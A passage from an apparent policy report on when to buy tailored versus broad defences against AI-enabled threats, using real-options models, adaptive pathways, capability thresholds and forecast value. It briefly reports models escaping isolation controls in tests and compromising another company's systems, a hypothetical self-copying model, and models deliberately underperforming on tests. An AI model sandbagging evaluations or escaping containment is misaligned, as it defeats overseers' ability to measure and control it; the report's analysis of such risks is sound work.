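The defence tailored to A from the previous section costs 8 units and prevents 90 units of harm if A arrives. If the government must decide today and the only alternative to A is a quiet future, it should buy the defence when the chance of A is above 9%.

Now suppose the government can wait a year, by which time it will know whether A is coming. Waiting means it never spends 8 units on a threat that isn't real, but A may strike before the defence is in place. If p is the chance that A is coming, and q is the chance that it then strikes too soon:

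value of buying now = 90p − 8

value of waiting = p(1 − q)(90 − 8)

If q is 10%, buying now is better than waiting only when p is above 49%. If p is 30%, buying now is worth 19 units and waiting is worth 22, so waiting is better even though buying now would easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The argument for waiting depends on the purchase being irreversible and on the new information being able to change the decision. If the supplier would refund the 8 units, the government could buy at once and lose nothing. The broad defence is a no-regret measure, so the government would buy it whatever it learned, and waiting would only leave people unprotected for a year. The argument therefore applies mainly to tailored defences.

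The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In their standard case, a project's value drifts up and down, and the investor can pay a fixed cost to start it at any time. The investor should wait until:

value of the project ÷ cost = β ÷ (β − 1)

Here β is the positive solution of:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − d)β − r = 0

In this equation, σ is the volatility, or how much the project's value typically fluctuates in a year, and r is the interest rate. The payout rate, d, is the yearly benefit the investor gives up by waiting, as a share of the finished project's value.

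If r and d are both 4%, the middle term disappears. At a volatility of 20%, β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2 and the project's value must reach 2 times its cost. At 40%, β is about 1.37 and the value must reach about 3.7 times the cost. The project would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test once its value equalled its cost.

A higher payout rate lowers the hurdle because waiting means giving up more. At a payout rate of 10% and the same interest rate, the two hurdles fall to about 1.3 and 2. For a defence, the payout is the harm it prevents each year. A filter that stops today's fraud has a high payout, while a defence against a weapon nobody has built yet has almost none.

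### Where the formula fits defence badly

These hurdles don't apply directly to a defence budget. The formula assumes that the investor can see the project's value and that this value changes gradually. The value of a defence depends on threats that nobody can price, and it can jump when a new AI model appears. The formula also assumes that the project starts working as soon as the investor pays, and that waiting forfeits only a steady stream of benefits. A defender who waits may lose nothing for years and then suffer a disaster. Attackers may also time their attacks to exploit the delay, whereas an oil company's delay doesn't affect the price of oil.

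Researchers have still found the idea useful in computer security. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that a company can sensibly hold back part of its security budget until a breach shows where the money would help. Some companies that do this may be avoiding spending on the wrong protection, though people often criticise them for only reacting to attacks.

Waiting to learn from breaches works best when they are frequent and small. A shop can learn something useful from losing a few hundred dollars to a new fraud, whereas a country that waits for its first AI-assisted pandemic suffers enormous harm to learn the same kind of lesson. Quiet periods are also hard to interpret, since a company with no known breaches may have good security, good luck or an intruder it hasn't noticed.

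However, companies can learn from each other's losses. A later paper in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) looks at information sharing from a real options perspective. If companies quickly report attacks to each other, each has less reason to wait for an attack of its own before investing. Herath and Herath (2008), in *Investments in Information Security*, warn that real options techniques apply quite differently to security than to ordinary IT spending.

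### Keeping tailored defences ready

A government can combine acting with waiting. In the invented loss table, suppose it deploys the broad defence and pays another 5 units to keep tailored defences against A and B ready to finish. The money might cover designs, supply contracts and trained staff. Finishing the right defence would cut the loss from 40 to 10. Let w be the probability that a warning comes early enough to finish it, and assume for now that finishing it costs nothing extra.

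If A has a probability of 0.6 and the rest is split evenly between B and C, the chance that either A or B arrives is 0.8. The expected loss is then:

42 + 5 − (0.8 × 30 × w) = 47 − 24w

Without the option, the expected loss is 42. Readiness therefore pays when w is above 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21. The threshold changes with the probability of A:

| Probability of A | Expected loss, broad defence alone | Expected loss, tailored to A now | Expected loss, broad defence plus readiness | Readiness is best when w is above |
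|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43 | 58 | 48 − 21w | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 42 | 47 − 24w | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 26 | 46 − 27w | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 40.5 | 18 | 45.5 − 28.5w | 0.96 |

Readiness is most attractive to a planner who is unsure which threat is coming but expects some warning. A planner who gives threat A a 90% chance should usually just buy the defence against it. The thresholds also rise with the cost of finishing the defence. At a probability of 0.6, an extra cost of 10 units would raise the threshold from 0.21 to 0.31.

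Readiness doesn't help against the unforeseen threat C, where it raises the loss from 50 to 55. A planner who follows minimax regret would reject readiness because its regret is 35 units if A arrives without warning, compared with 30 for the broad defence alone.

The value of w depends largely on how long it takes to finish the defence. Suppose the first clear warning is equally likely to come at any time in the 12 months before an attack. At a probability of 0.6, readiness is worthwhile if the government can finish within about nine and a half months. At 0.8, it must finish within about three. Standby vaccine factories are meant to shorten this delay. The government must also recognise the warning and act on it, which is easier if it has agreed in advance on the conditions that will trigger the switch.

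### Piloting before committing

With new technology, an organisation may learn more from a small trial than from waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a pilot, or wait to see how much AI improves. Full deployment brings immediate benefits, but the installed system benefits from only part of later progress in AI. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing about its own operations. A pilot brings no immediate benefit, but it builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable.

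A pilot is better than waiting when it is expected to add more value to the later decision than it costs. In one of Tewari's examples, the company expects AI to become 80% more useful, and a system installed today would capture a fifth of that improvement. The pilot costs 0.12 units and is worth 0.117 after subtracting that cost, while waiting is worth 0.014 and full deployment loses 0.098. The company could pay up to about 0.22 for the pilot before waiting became better. If the installed system could capture four fifths of the improvement, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and the company should deploy fully now.

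More uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can decline to deploy if AI disappoints. It doesn't change the value of deploying immediately. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose the numbers for illustration, so only the reasoning applies to defence.

A hospital could use that reasoning when it considers AI tools that find flaws in its software. A trial would be useful with later tools and against many threats if it taught staff to check and install fixes quickly, rather than only showing off one product. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, recommends starting gradually, with a scan that can read one collection of code but not change it, and letting the AI do more as the team gains confidence.

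Tewari's model assumes that a failed pilot loses only what it cost, but trials of powerful AI can do more damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes internal security tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

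### Adopting AI while learning about its harms

Economists have used similar reasoning to ask how fast society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

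In their numerical example, the initial chance of an eventual disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then slowly add the others. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, but almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

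This result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about a technology's harms over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use the technology. For example, a laboratory test may show that a chatbot gives correct answers without showing how it affects students who use it all year.

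A simple version of Gans's model, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit a year and, if it is harmful, also does 4 units of damage a year. Over two years with no chance to learn whether it is harmful, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 25%. If the first year of use shows whether AI is harmful, and society can then stop using it, adoption is worthwhile up to 40%. When society can't stop, Gans finds that an optimist should adopt more slowly than if learning were impossible, while a pessimist may have reason to adopt a little to learn.

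In practice, people haven't followed anything like a 40-year schedule. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that regulators decide case by case whether to allow a system's release at once or require a controlled trial, then release or withdraw the system based on the trial's results.

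Waiting to adopt AI reduces exposure to its risks, because a technology that nobody has adopted does no harm, but waiting to buy a defence prolongs exposure to the threat. A government could therefore reasonably delay putting AI in charge of its power grid while moving quickly to protect the grid from other people's AI.

Gans also finds that preparing to limit harm can make learning less valuable. In the loss table, the broad defence likewise reduces the value of learning which threat is coming. A timely warning of A would cut an undefended country's loss by 90 units, from 100 to 10, but would cut it by only 30 if the country already had the broad defence.

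### Slowing AI development to build protection

People can also try to delay the threat itself and use the time to prepare. Delay is worthwhile only if the preparation works, and for advanced AI nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this.

Gan's regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

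Without any safety research, the risk from the last and most dangerous model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that fits the forecasters' judgments. The whole task would take about 17.2 months, and the regulator has 30 (the original 18 plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as this (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can keep both promises.

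A real plan must also leave some computing power for development. In Gan's example, the company does only safety research for 12 months and then repeats its original development path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

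Slowing down can also increase risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the share of computing power for improving AI from 50% to 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. If the company still devotes its usual share of computing power to safety, a pause reduces the total risk when it starts early but increases it when it starts after about month 16. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

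Gan's figures are based on other people's judgments rather than measurements. The model also assumes that the company obeys and that the regulator can measure the risk. The result is still useful because it shows that anyone who recommends delay also needs some evidence about what the extra time will achieve.

### When waiting costs too much

Delay is most dangerous when a defence takes a long time to build. A government that needs three years to replace old hospital software gains little from a warning six months before an attack. New laws also take time. Winter and Bullock point to the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the rules that govern it.

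The case for waiting is also weaker when the harm is irreversible. Deaths that the defence might have prevented cannot be undone, just as the money spent on it cannot be recovered. In the first example in this section, buying now was better than waiting only if the chance of A was above 49%. If A were ten times as bad, and the defence prevented 900 units of harm for the same price, the threshold would fall to about 8%.

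OpenAI argues that defenders against cyberattacks have a further reason to hurry. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI's *Defense Factory* says this advantage arises because defenders can give AI direct access to their own code, and because they can use the most advanced models while attackers rely on weaker ones that anyone can download. In August 2026, Brockman said the downloadable models' cyber abilities were only a few months behind those of the most advanced models.

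If the window exists, a defence bought later will prevent less harm, because attackers will already have found many of the flaws. Suppose waiting a year halves the harm the defence in the first example can prevent, from 90 units to 45. The threshold for buying now then falls from 49% to 14%.

There is limited evidence for a window in which defenders have the advantage. OpenAI, which sells defensive tools, states that its chart of the gap between defenders and attackers is illustrative, not a measurement or forecast. The NCSC's warning that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders also casts doubt on the window. A hospital with old software and nobody to install the fixes may never have had an advantage over attackers.

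Quick checks are worth doing even if OpenAI is wrong about the window, because they take so little effort that there is almost nothing to gain by waiting. Brockman asked ChatGPT to examine his personal website, and it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Larger organisations have more work to do, and OpenAI's own recent effort to find and fix its flaws took more than 250 people. Even if the window is real, it is mainly a reason to fix existing flaws quickly, and a much weaker reason to commit early to a tailored defence against an attack that may never come.

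### Options that nobody uses or gives up

Building in stages works only if someone eventually decides whether to continue. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned in 2004 that many projects companies call options are neither expanded nor abandoned. As Tewari summarises their argument, a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision at the end.

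Defence programmes could easily fall into this trap. A team that keeps a defence ready against threat A can always say that A may still come, and A's absence so far doesn't prove the team wrong. Officials would take the blame if they closed the programme and A arrived the next year, but they are unlikely to be blamed for renewing it. Meanwhile, trained staff leave and suppliers close production lines, so the defence may no longer be ready even though the government still pays for it.

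In the loss table, readiness required a single payment of 5 units. If the government had to pay 5 units every year instead, it would have spent 25 after five years, which is more than the expected loss readiness could prevent. When threat A has a probability of 0.6, readiness reduces the expected loss by at most 24 units, even if a warning is certain to come in time.

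## Setting triggers for the switch from general to tailored defences

A government can avoid paying for readiness indefinitely by agreeing in advance what evidence would make it finish a tailored defence or stop work on it. An adaptive pathway extends this to a whole plan by setting out a sequence of measures and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The best-known examples come from flood defence, where a wall may last a century and nobody knows how far the sea will rise.

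### How an adaptive pathway works

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. The main steps are:

1. Find each measure's tipping point, the condition in which it stops meeting its goal. A dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre.
2. Use several scenarios to estimate how soon that condition could arrive.
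3. Map the routes onward. For each tipping point, planners list the measures that could take over, leaving out any that an earlier choice has ruled out. The result looks like a metro map, with measures as lines and tipping points as the places where planners must change.
4. Choose signposts, the things to monitor.
5. Set triggers, the values of those signposts at which work on the next measure begins. Each trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to build.

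The tipping point is a condition, so people can agree on it without agreeing on when it will be reached. Suppose a government has the broad defence from the invented loss table and will accept a loss of at most 45 under threat A. The loss is 40 now but grows as attackers improve. The defence reaches its tipping point in five years if the loss grows by 1 unit a year, or in one year if it grows by 5. Officials who disagree about how fast the loss will grow can still agree to track it and to start work on the tailored defence before the loss reaches 45.

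### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

England's Environment Agency adopted a plan of this kind in 2012 to protect London and the rest of the Thames estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. Engineers designed the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in use since 1982, to give enough protection until about 2030, but the agency concluded that it could do so until about 2070. The plan assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but the agency also checked that its routes could cope with extreme water levels 2.7 metres higher than today's.

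The early measures, which are fairly cheap, are to maintain and raise the existing walls and keep land free for later defences. Later measures could include modifying the barrier to hold back higher tides, storing floodwater on low-lying land, and building a new barrier further downstream. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls and development on the floodplain. It reviews the plan fully every ten years, with a shorter review in between.

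The reviews led the agency in 2023 to bring forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency also intends to choose the long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier by 2040 and have it working by 2070, which leaves thirty years for design, approval and construction. The case is good evidence that regular monitoring can move a deadline decades before the danger arrives, but weaker evidence that a government will make the most expensive switch on time, because that decision is still to come.

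Even here, the indicators can mislead. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier season, but mostly to relieve river flooding after exceptional rain. Anyone who only counted closures might have concluded that the sea was rising much faster than expected.

Planners for AI threats have less time than flood planners and nothing like a tide gauge to measure the threat. Kolt and colleagues found that prominent AI governance frameworks include ways to adapt but don't state what information would prompt a change. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets officials revise its list of high-risk uses but doesn't make clear what evidence they would need. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But they also argue that the case for strong action can weaken over time. Closing a border, for example,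 works only before a disease has spread. Without an agreed trigger, an official may wait for better evidence until the measure no longer works.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

AI developers already use triggers in their safety frameworks. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. A company tests a model for dangerous abilities, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further.

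In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model has High cybersecurity capability if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

OpenAI has since acted on the higher threshold. In September 2026, it said its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It still planned to release the model broadly. Crossing the threshold changed the release plan, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it and chose the response,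 while preparing to sell shares to the public.

These thresholds govern only what a developer does with its own model, although outsiders such as hospitals and water companies could use them as signposts. If freely downloadable models match Astra's abilities during 2027, as the NCSC expects, defenders will have had about four to sixteen months to prepare after the September announcement. An organisation that needs longer would have to start preparing at the High threshold instead.

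A threshold is also less useful if companies can relax it under pressure. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without them. This protects a careful company from falling behind a careless one, but the safeguards could weaken just as the danger grows.

### Automatic responses or reassessment

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), warns against letting indicators trigger a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams, mastered tests meant to stay hard for years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The researchers suggest this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response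 depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

They would use indicators to organise regular reassessment instead. The indicators cover reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic usefulness, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter to national security. They still want concrete triggers for revisiting a plan. Planners who had assumed slow progress would need to revise that assumption if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if they had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

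Past milestones are weak evidence against agreed triggers, because no government had promised to do anything when an AI system passed a bar exam. The lack of a response shows only that a milestone is easy to ignore when no response has been agreed. Reassessment has a weakness too, because a committee can reassess every year without deciding anything.

As a compromise, the trigger could require a named official to decide by a fixed date how to respond, with a default measure taking effect if the official did nothing. Automatic responses make more sense for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring.

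Sarma and colleagues also argue that different policies need different evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests before its release, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, if the government has already built the system to deliver it.

### When prevention fails

Most developers' triggers are meant to prevent harm. Mengesha argues that nobody has planned how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a cyberattack that disabled the safety controls at a biological laboratory might not match any trigger, because developers' frameworks treat cyber and biological risks separately. In another of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, and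 the danger is unclear. The organisations involved might first discuss such a case during the crisis.

Uncertainty about other people's responses also discourages preparation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. When they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even though everyone preferred the cooperative outcome.

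Mengesha proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. A public authority would write scenarios, and each organisation would file the threshold at which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts, such as forty hospitals relying on the same small company to restore their systems. Organisations could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when they reached their thresholds.

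The International Health Regulations are a partial precedent because they require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time. But organisations could file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and officials could mistake a full registry for real preparation. Mengesha acknowledges both risks and would hold regular exercises, without which a registry would probably do little.

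### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A recent alarm shows how much a prepared replacement can help. Secure websites, payments and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems supposed to be too hard for attackers to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most widely used methods, so the US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

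On 2 December 2026, America's signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had reported discoveries that affected some systems currently in use. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

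Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems are due to finish earlier.

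They could set such an early date largely because a replacement already existed. NIST had taken about eight years to get from its request to finished standards. If that work had begun in December 2026 and taken as long, the standards would have arrived in about 2034. Much of the installation was also done. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports an NCSC estimate that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

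Luck also helped, because the tailored defence that cryptographers had built against quantum computers happened to avoid weaknesses that AI found by other means. AI had already significantly weakened another candidate, the proposed post-quantum signature scheme HAWK, in a July attack described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

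Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the paper to the warning, but the NCSC said the next day that they were separate. The paper described no practical break, and the NCSC saw no reason to change its migration timetable because of it (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). An organisation that treated the paper as a trigger might have delayed adopting the standards in the same week that the NSA urged faster adoption.

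The warning sped up existing government plans. Earlier in the year, an executive order had moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems but insisted that meeting it was not optional.

Finishing will be harder for organisations with fewer engineers than Anthropic and OpenAI. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) says the NSA's steps will take months to years. Some have to happen in order. For example, an organisation can't issue new digital certificates until it has set up the authorities that sign them. Only 16 post-quantum products had the relevant federal certification as of September. The institute therefore supports starting immediately but expects that trying to finish immediately would cause outages.

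Some equipment can't be updated after purchase, so organisations have to make the decision when they buy it. New US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it, is the broad counterpart to the new standards. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of the migration, because cryptography is now changing faster than organisations are used to. Agility doesn't protect a system by itself, but it makes the next switch faster, whichever algorithm fails.

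### How early to set a trigger

The basic timing rule is:

latest trigger date = date of need − (decision time + build time + margin)

If officials need 3 months to decide, engineers need 9 months to build and planners want a 3-month margin, the trigger must come at least 15 months before the defence is needed. The August warning that Axios reported came far too late to be the trigger for a hospital that needs 3 years to replace its software.

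Decision time includes checking that the alarm is real. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that this is easy for an attack like the one on HAWK, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. Experts may need to check a subtler result that only speeds up an attack, even if it comes with a computer-checked proof, because they have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

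A tailored defence can also be needed before the attack it guards against is possible. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a hospital's medical records must stay secret for ten years and attackers may be able to break the current encryption in twelve, the hospital needs new encryption within two years. If switching takes three years, it should have started a year ago.

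Most AI indicators measure ability, not time, so planners have to convert the lead time into a trigger level. For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that threat A becomes serious when AI can complete attacks that would take a skilled person 64 hours.

| Doubling time | Trigger level with 15 months' lead time | Trigger level with 9 months' lead time |
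|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.8 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 8 months | 17.4 hours | 29.3 hours |

A planner who expects ability to double every 8 months would set the trigger at 17.4 hours. If it actually doubles every 4 months, that trigger gives only 7.5 months' notice instead of 15. A planner unsure of the rate should assume the faster one or shorten the lead time. Paying to keep a defence nearly finished, as in the previous section, could cut the lead time from 15 months to 9 and let the government wait for stronger evidence.

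Infrequent monitoring also reduces warning time. If the indicator doubles every 4 months and officials check it once a year, it can grow eightfold between checks. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

### False alarms, late alarms and gamed indicators

An early trigger gives more time to prepare but will usually produce more false alarms. Suppose the government has the broad defence and a nearly finished defence against threat A, which has a 10% chance of arriving this year. Finishing the defence costs 10 units and, if A arrives, cuts the loss from 40 units to 10. The last column shows the result if finishing it would prevent a loss of 300 units instead of 30.

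| Trigger | Real threats caught in time | False alarms when A isn't coming | Expected gain | Expected gain if A is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 30% | −0.9 | 23.4 |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 0.75 | 17.0 |

The strict trigger is better for the ordinary threat, but the sensitive one is better for the severe threat, where a late alarm does far more harm than a false one.

The table leaves out how false alarms affect later alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Governments can limit this by using two triggers. A sensitive trigger would start cheap work that is useful even if the alarm is false, such as listing which systems use vulnerable encryption, and a strict trigger would start the expensive work.

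Companies can also distort the indicators. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking and released a substantially different one. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions before announcing its o3 model's score. Both developers had reason to want high scores. When a high score would trigger safety restrictions, a developer may want a low one, while a company selling defences may benefit from an alarm. Models can distort results too. Apollo Research found in 2024 that some deliberately did worse on arithmetic tests after reading that high scores would have unwelcome consequences.

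Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that outsiders run and keep secret, questions that change regularly, and several indicators instead of one. Suppose planners use three independent indicators, each of which catches 80% of real threats and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If they act when any one fires, they catch 99% of threats but get false alarms 27% of the time. If they wait for all three, they get almost no false alarms but catch only 51% of threats. If they act when at least two fire, they catch 90%, with false alarms about 3% of the time. The advantage of combining indicators shrinks if all three depend on the same developer's tests, because one distorted result could then affect them all.

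Triggers for stopping need the same care. A government that pays 5 units a year to keep a defence ready could agree to end the programme after two years unless at least two of the three indicators have risen by a stated amount. Officials would have to justify renewing the programme, and nobody would have to prove that threat A will never come in order to end it.

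## How much better forecasts and threat intelligence are worth

A government can also pay for better warnings by hiring forecasters, testing AI models or watching attackers. The value of information is how much the expected loss falls when the government learns something before deciding. The government should pay no more than this for a forecast, with the payment and the losses measured in the same units.

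### What a perfect forecast would save

Suppose someone could tell the government for certain which threat in the invented loss table was coming. If it was A or B, the government would buy the matching tailored defence and lose 10. If it was C, the government would buy the broad defence and lose 50. When A has a probability of 0.6 and B and C are equally likely, the expected loss is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18

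Without the forecast, the lowest expected loss is 42, so the forecast is worth 24. If A has a probability of 0.8, the forecast lowers the expected loss from 26 to 14 and is worth only 12. A planner who is already fairly sure has less to gain, because the forecast will usually confirm the purchase they were about to make.

A perfect forecast of whether A was coming, and nothing else, would be worth 18 units at a probability of 0.6. The other 6 units come from knowing when to buy the defence tailored to B.

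### What an unreliable report would save

Intelligence is often wrong. Suppose an agency reports either "A" or "not A", and is right 80% of the time whichever is true. The government can combine the report with its earlier estimate:

new odds of A = old odds × (chance of this report if A is coming ÷ chance of this report if A isn't coming)

A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. A report of "A" multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which raises the probability to about 86%. A report of "not A" divides the odds by 4, which lowers the probability to about 27%. The break-even probability is 60%, so the government should buy the defence tailored to A if the report is "A" and the broad defence if it is "not A".

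| What is coming | Report | Probability | Purchase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "A" | 0.48 | Tailored to A | 10 |
| A | "not A" | 0.12 | Broad | 40 |
| B or C | "not A" | 0.32 | Broad | 45 on average |
| B or C | "A" | 0.08 | Tailored to A | 90 |

The expected loss is 31.2, so the report is worth 10.8. The same calculation for other starting probabilities gives:

| Probability of A before the report | Lowest expected loss without information | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of a report that is right 80% of the time |
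|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 24 | 10.8 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the probability of A is 60%, the point at which the government is indifferent between the broad defence and the one tailored to A. At 90%, the agency's report is worth nothing, even though it is right four times out of five. A report of "not A" would lower the probability only to 69%, which is still above the break-even point, so the government would buy the tailored defence either way. At 20%, a report of "A" would raise the probability only to 50%, so the government would buy the broad defence either way. The report can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 27% and 86%.

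Confident planners also need more accurate sources. A report that is right 70% of the time is worth 7.2 to a planner who gives A a 60% chance, but nothing to one who gives it an 80% chance. A report has no value to a planner who follows minimax regret unless it is certain to be right, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

Before paying for a forecast, officials can write down what they would do after each possible answer. If they would do the same thing in every case, they should spend the money elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official judge whether a policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how fast AI would advance under different levels of investment.

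### How good AI forecasts have been

Forecasts of when AI will match people have changed too quickly to be much use for timing a defence. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date was 2047. In the later survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, even though the two questions sound similar. The median on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition of AGI sets a lower bar than the survey questions do.

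Sarma and colleagues, who collected these figures, find it somewhat reassuring that different methods have moved in the same direction. But nobody can yet check the long-range forecasts against outcomes, so we can't yet know whether events that forecasters rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. The date of AGI may also be the wrong thing for defenders to forecast, because AI could become dangerous in hacking or biology well before it meets any definition of AGI.

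Shorter-term forecasts do have a track record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on other questions, to forecast risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

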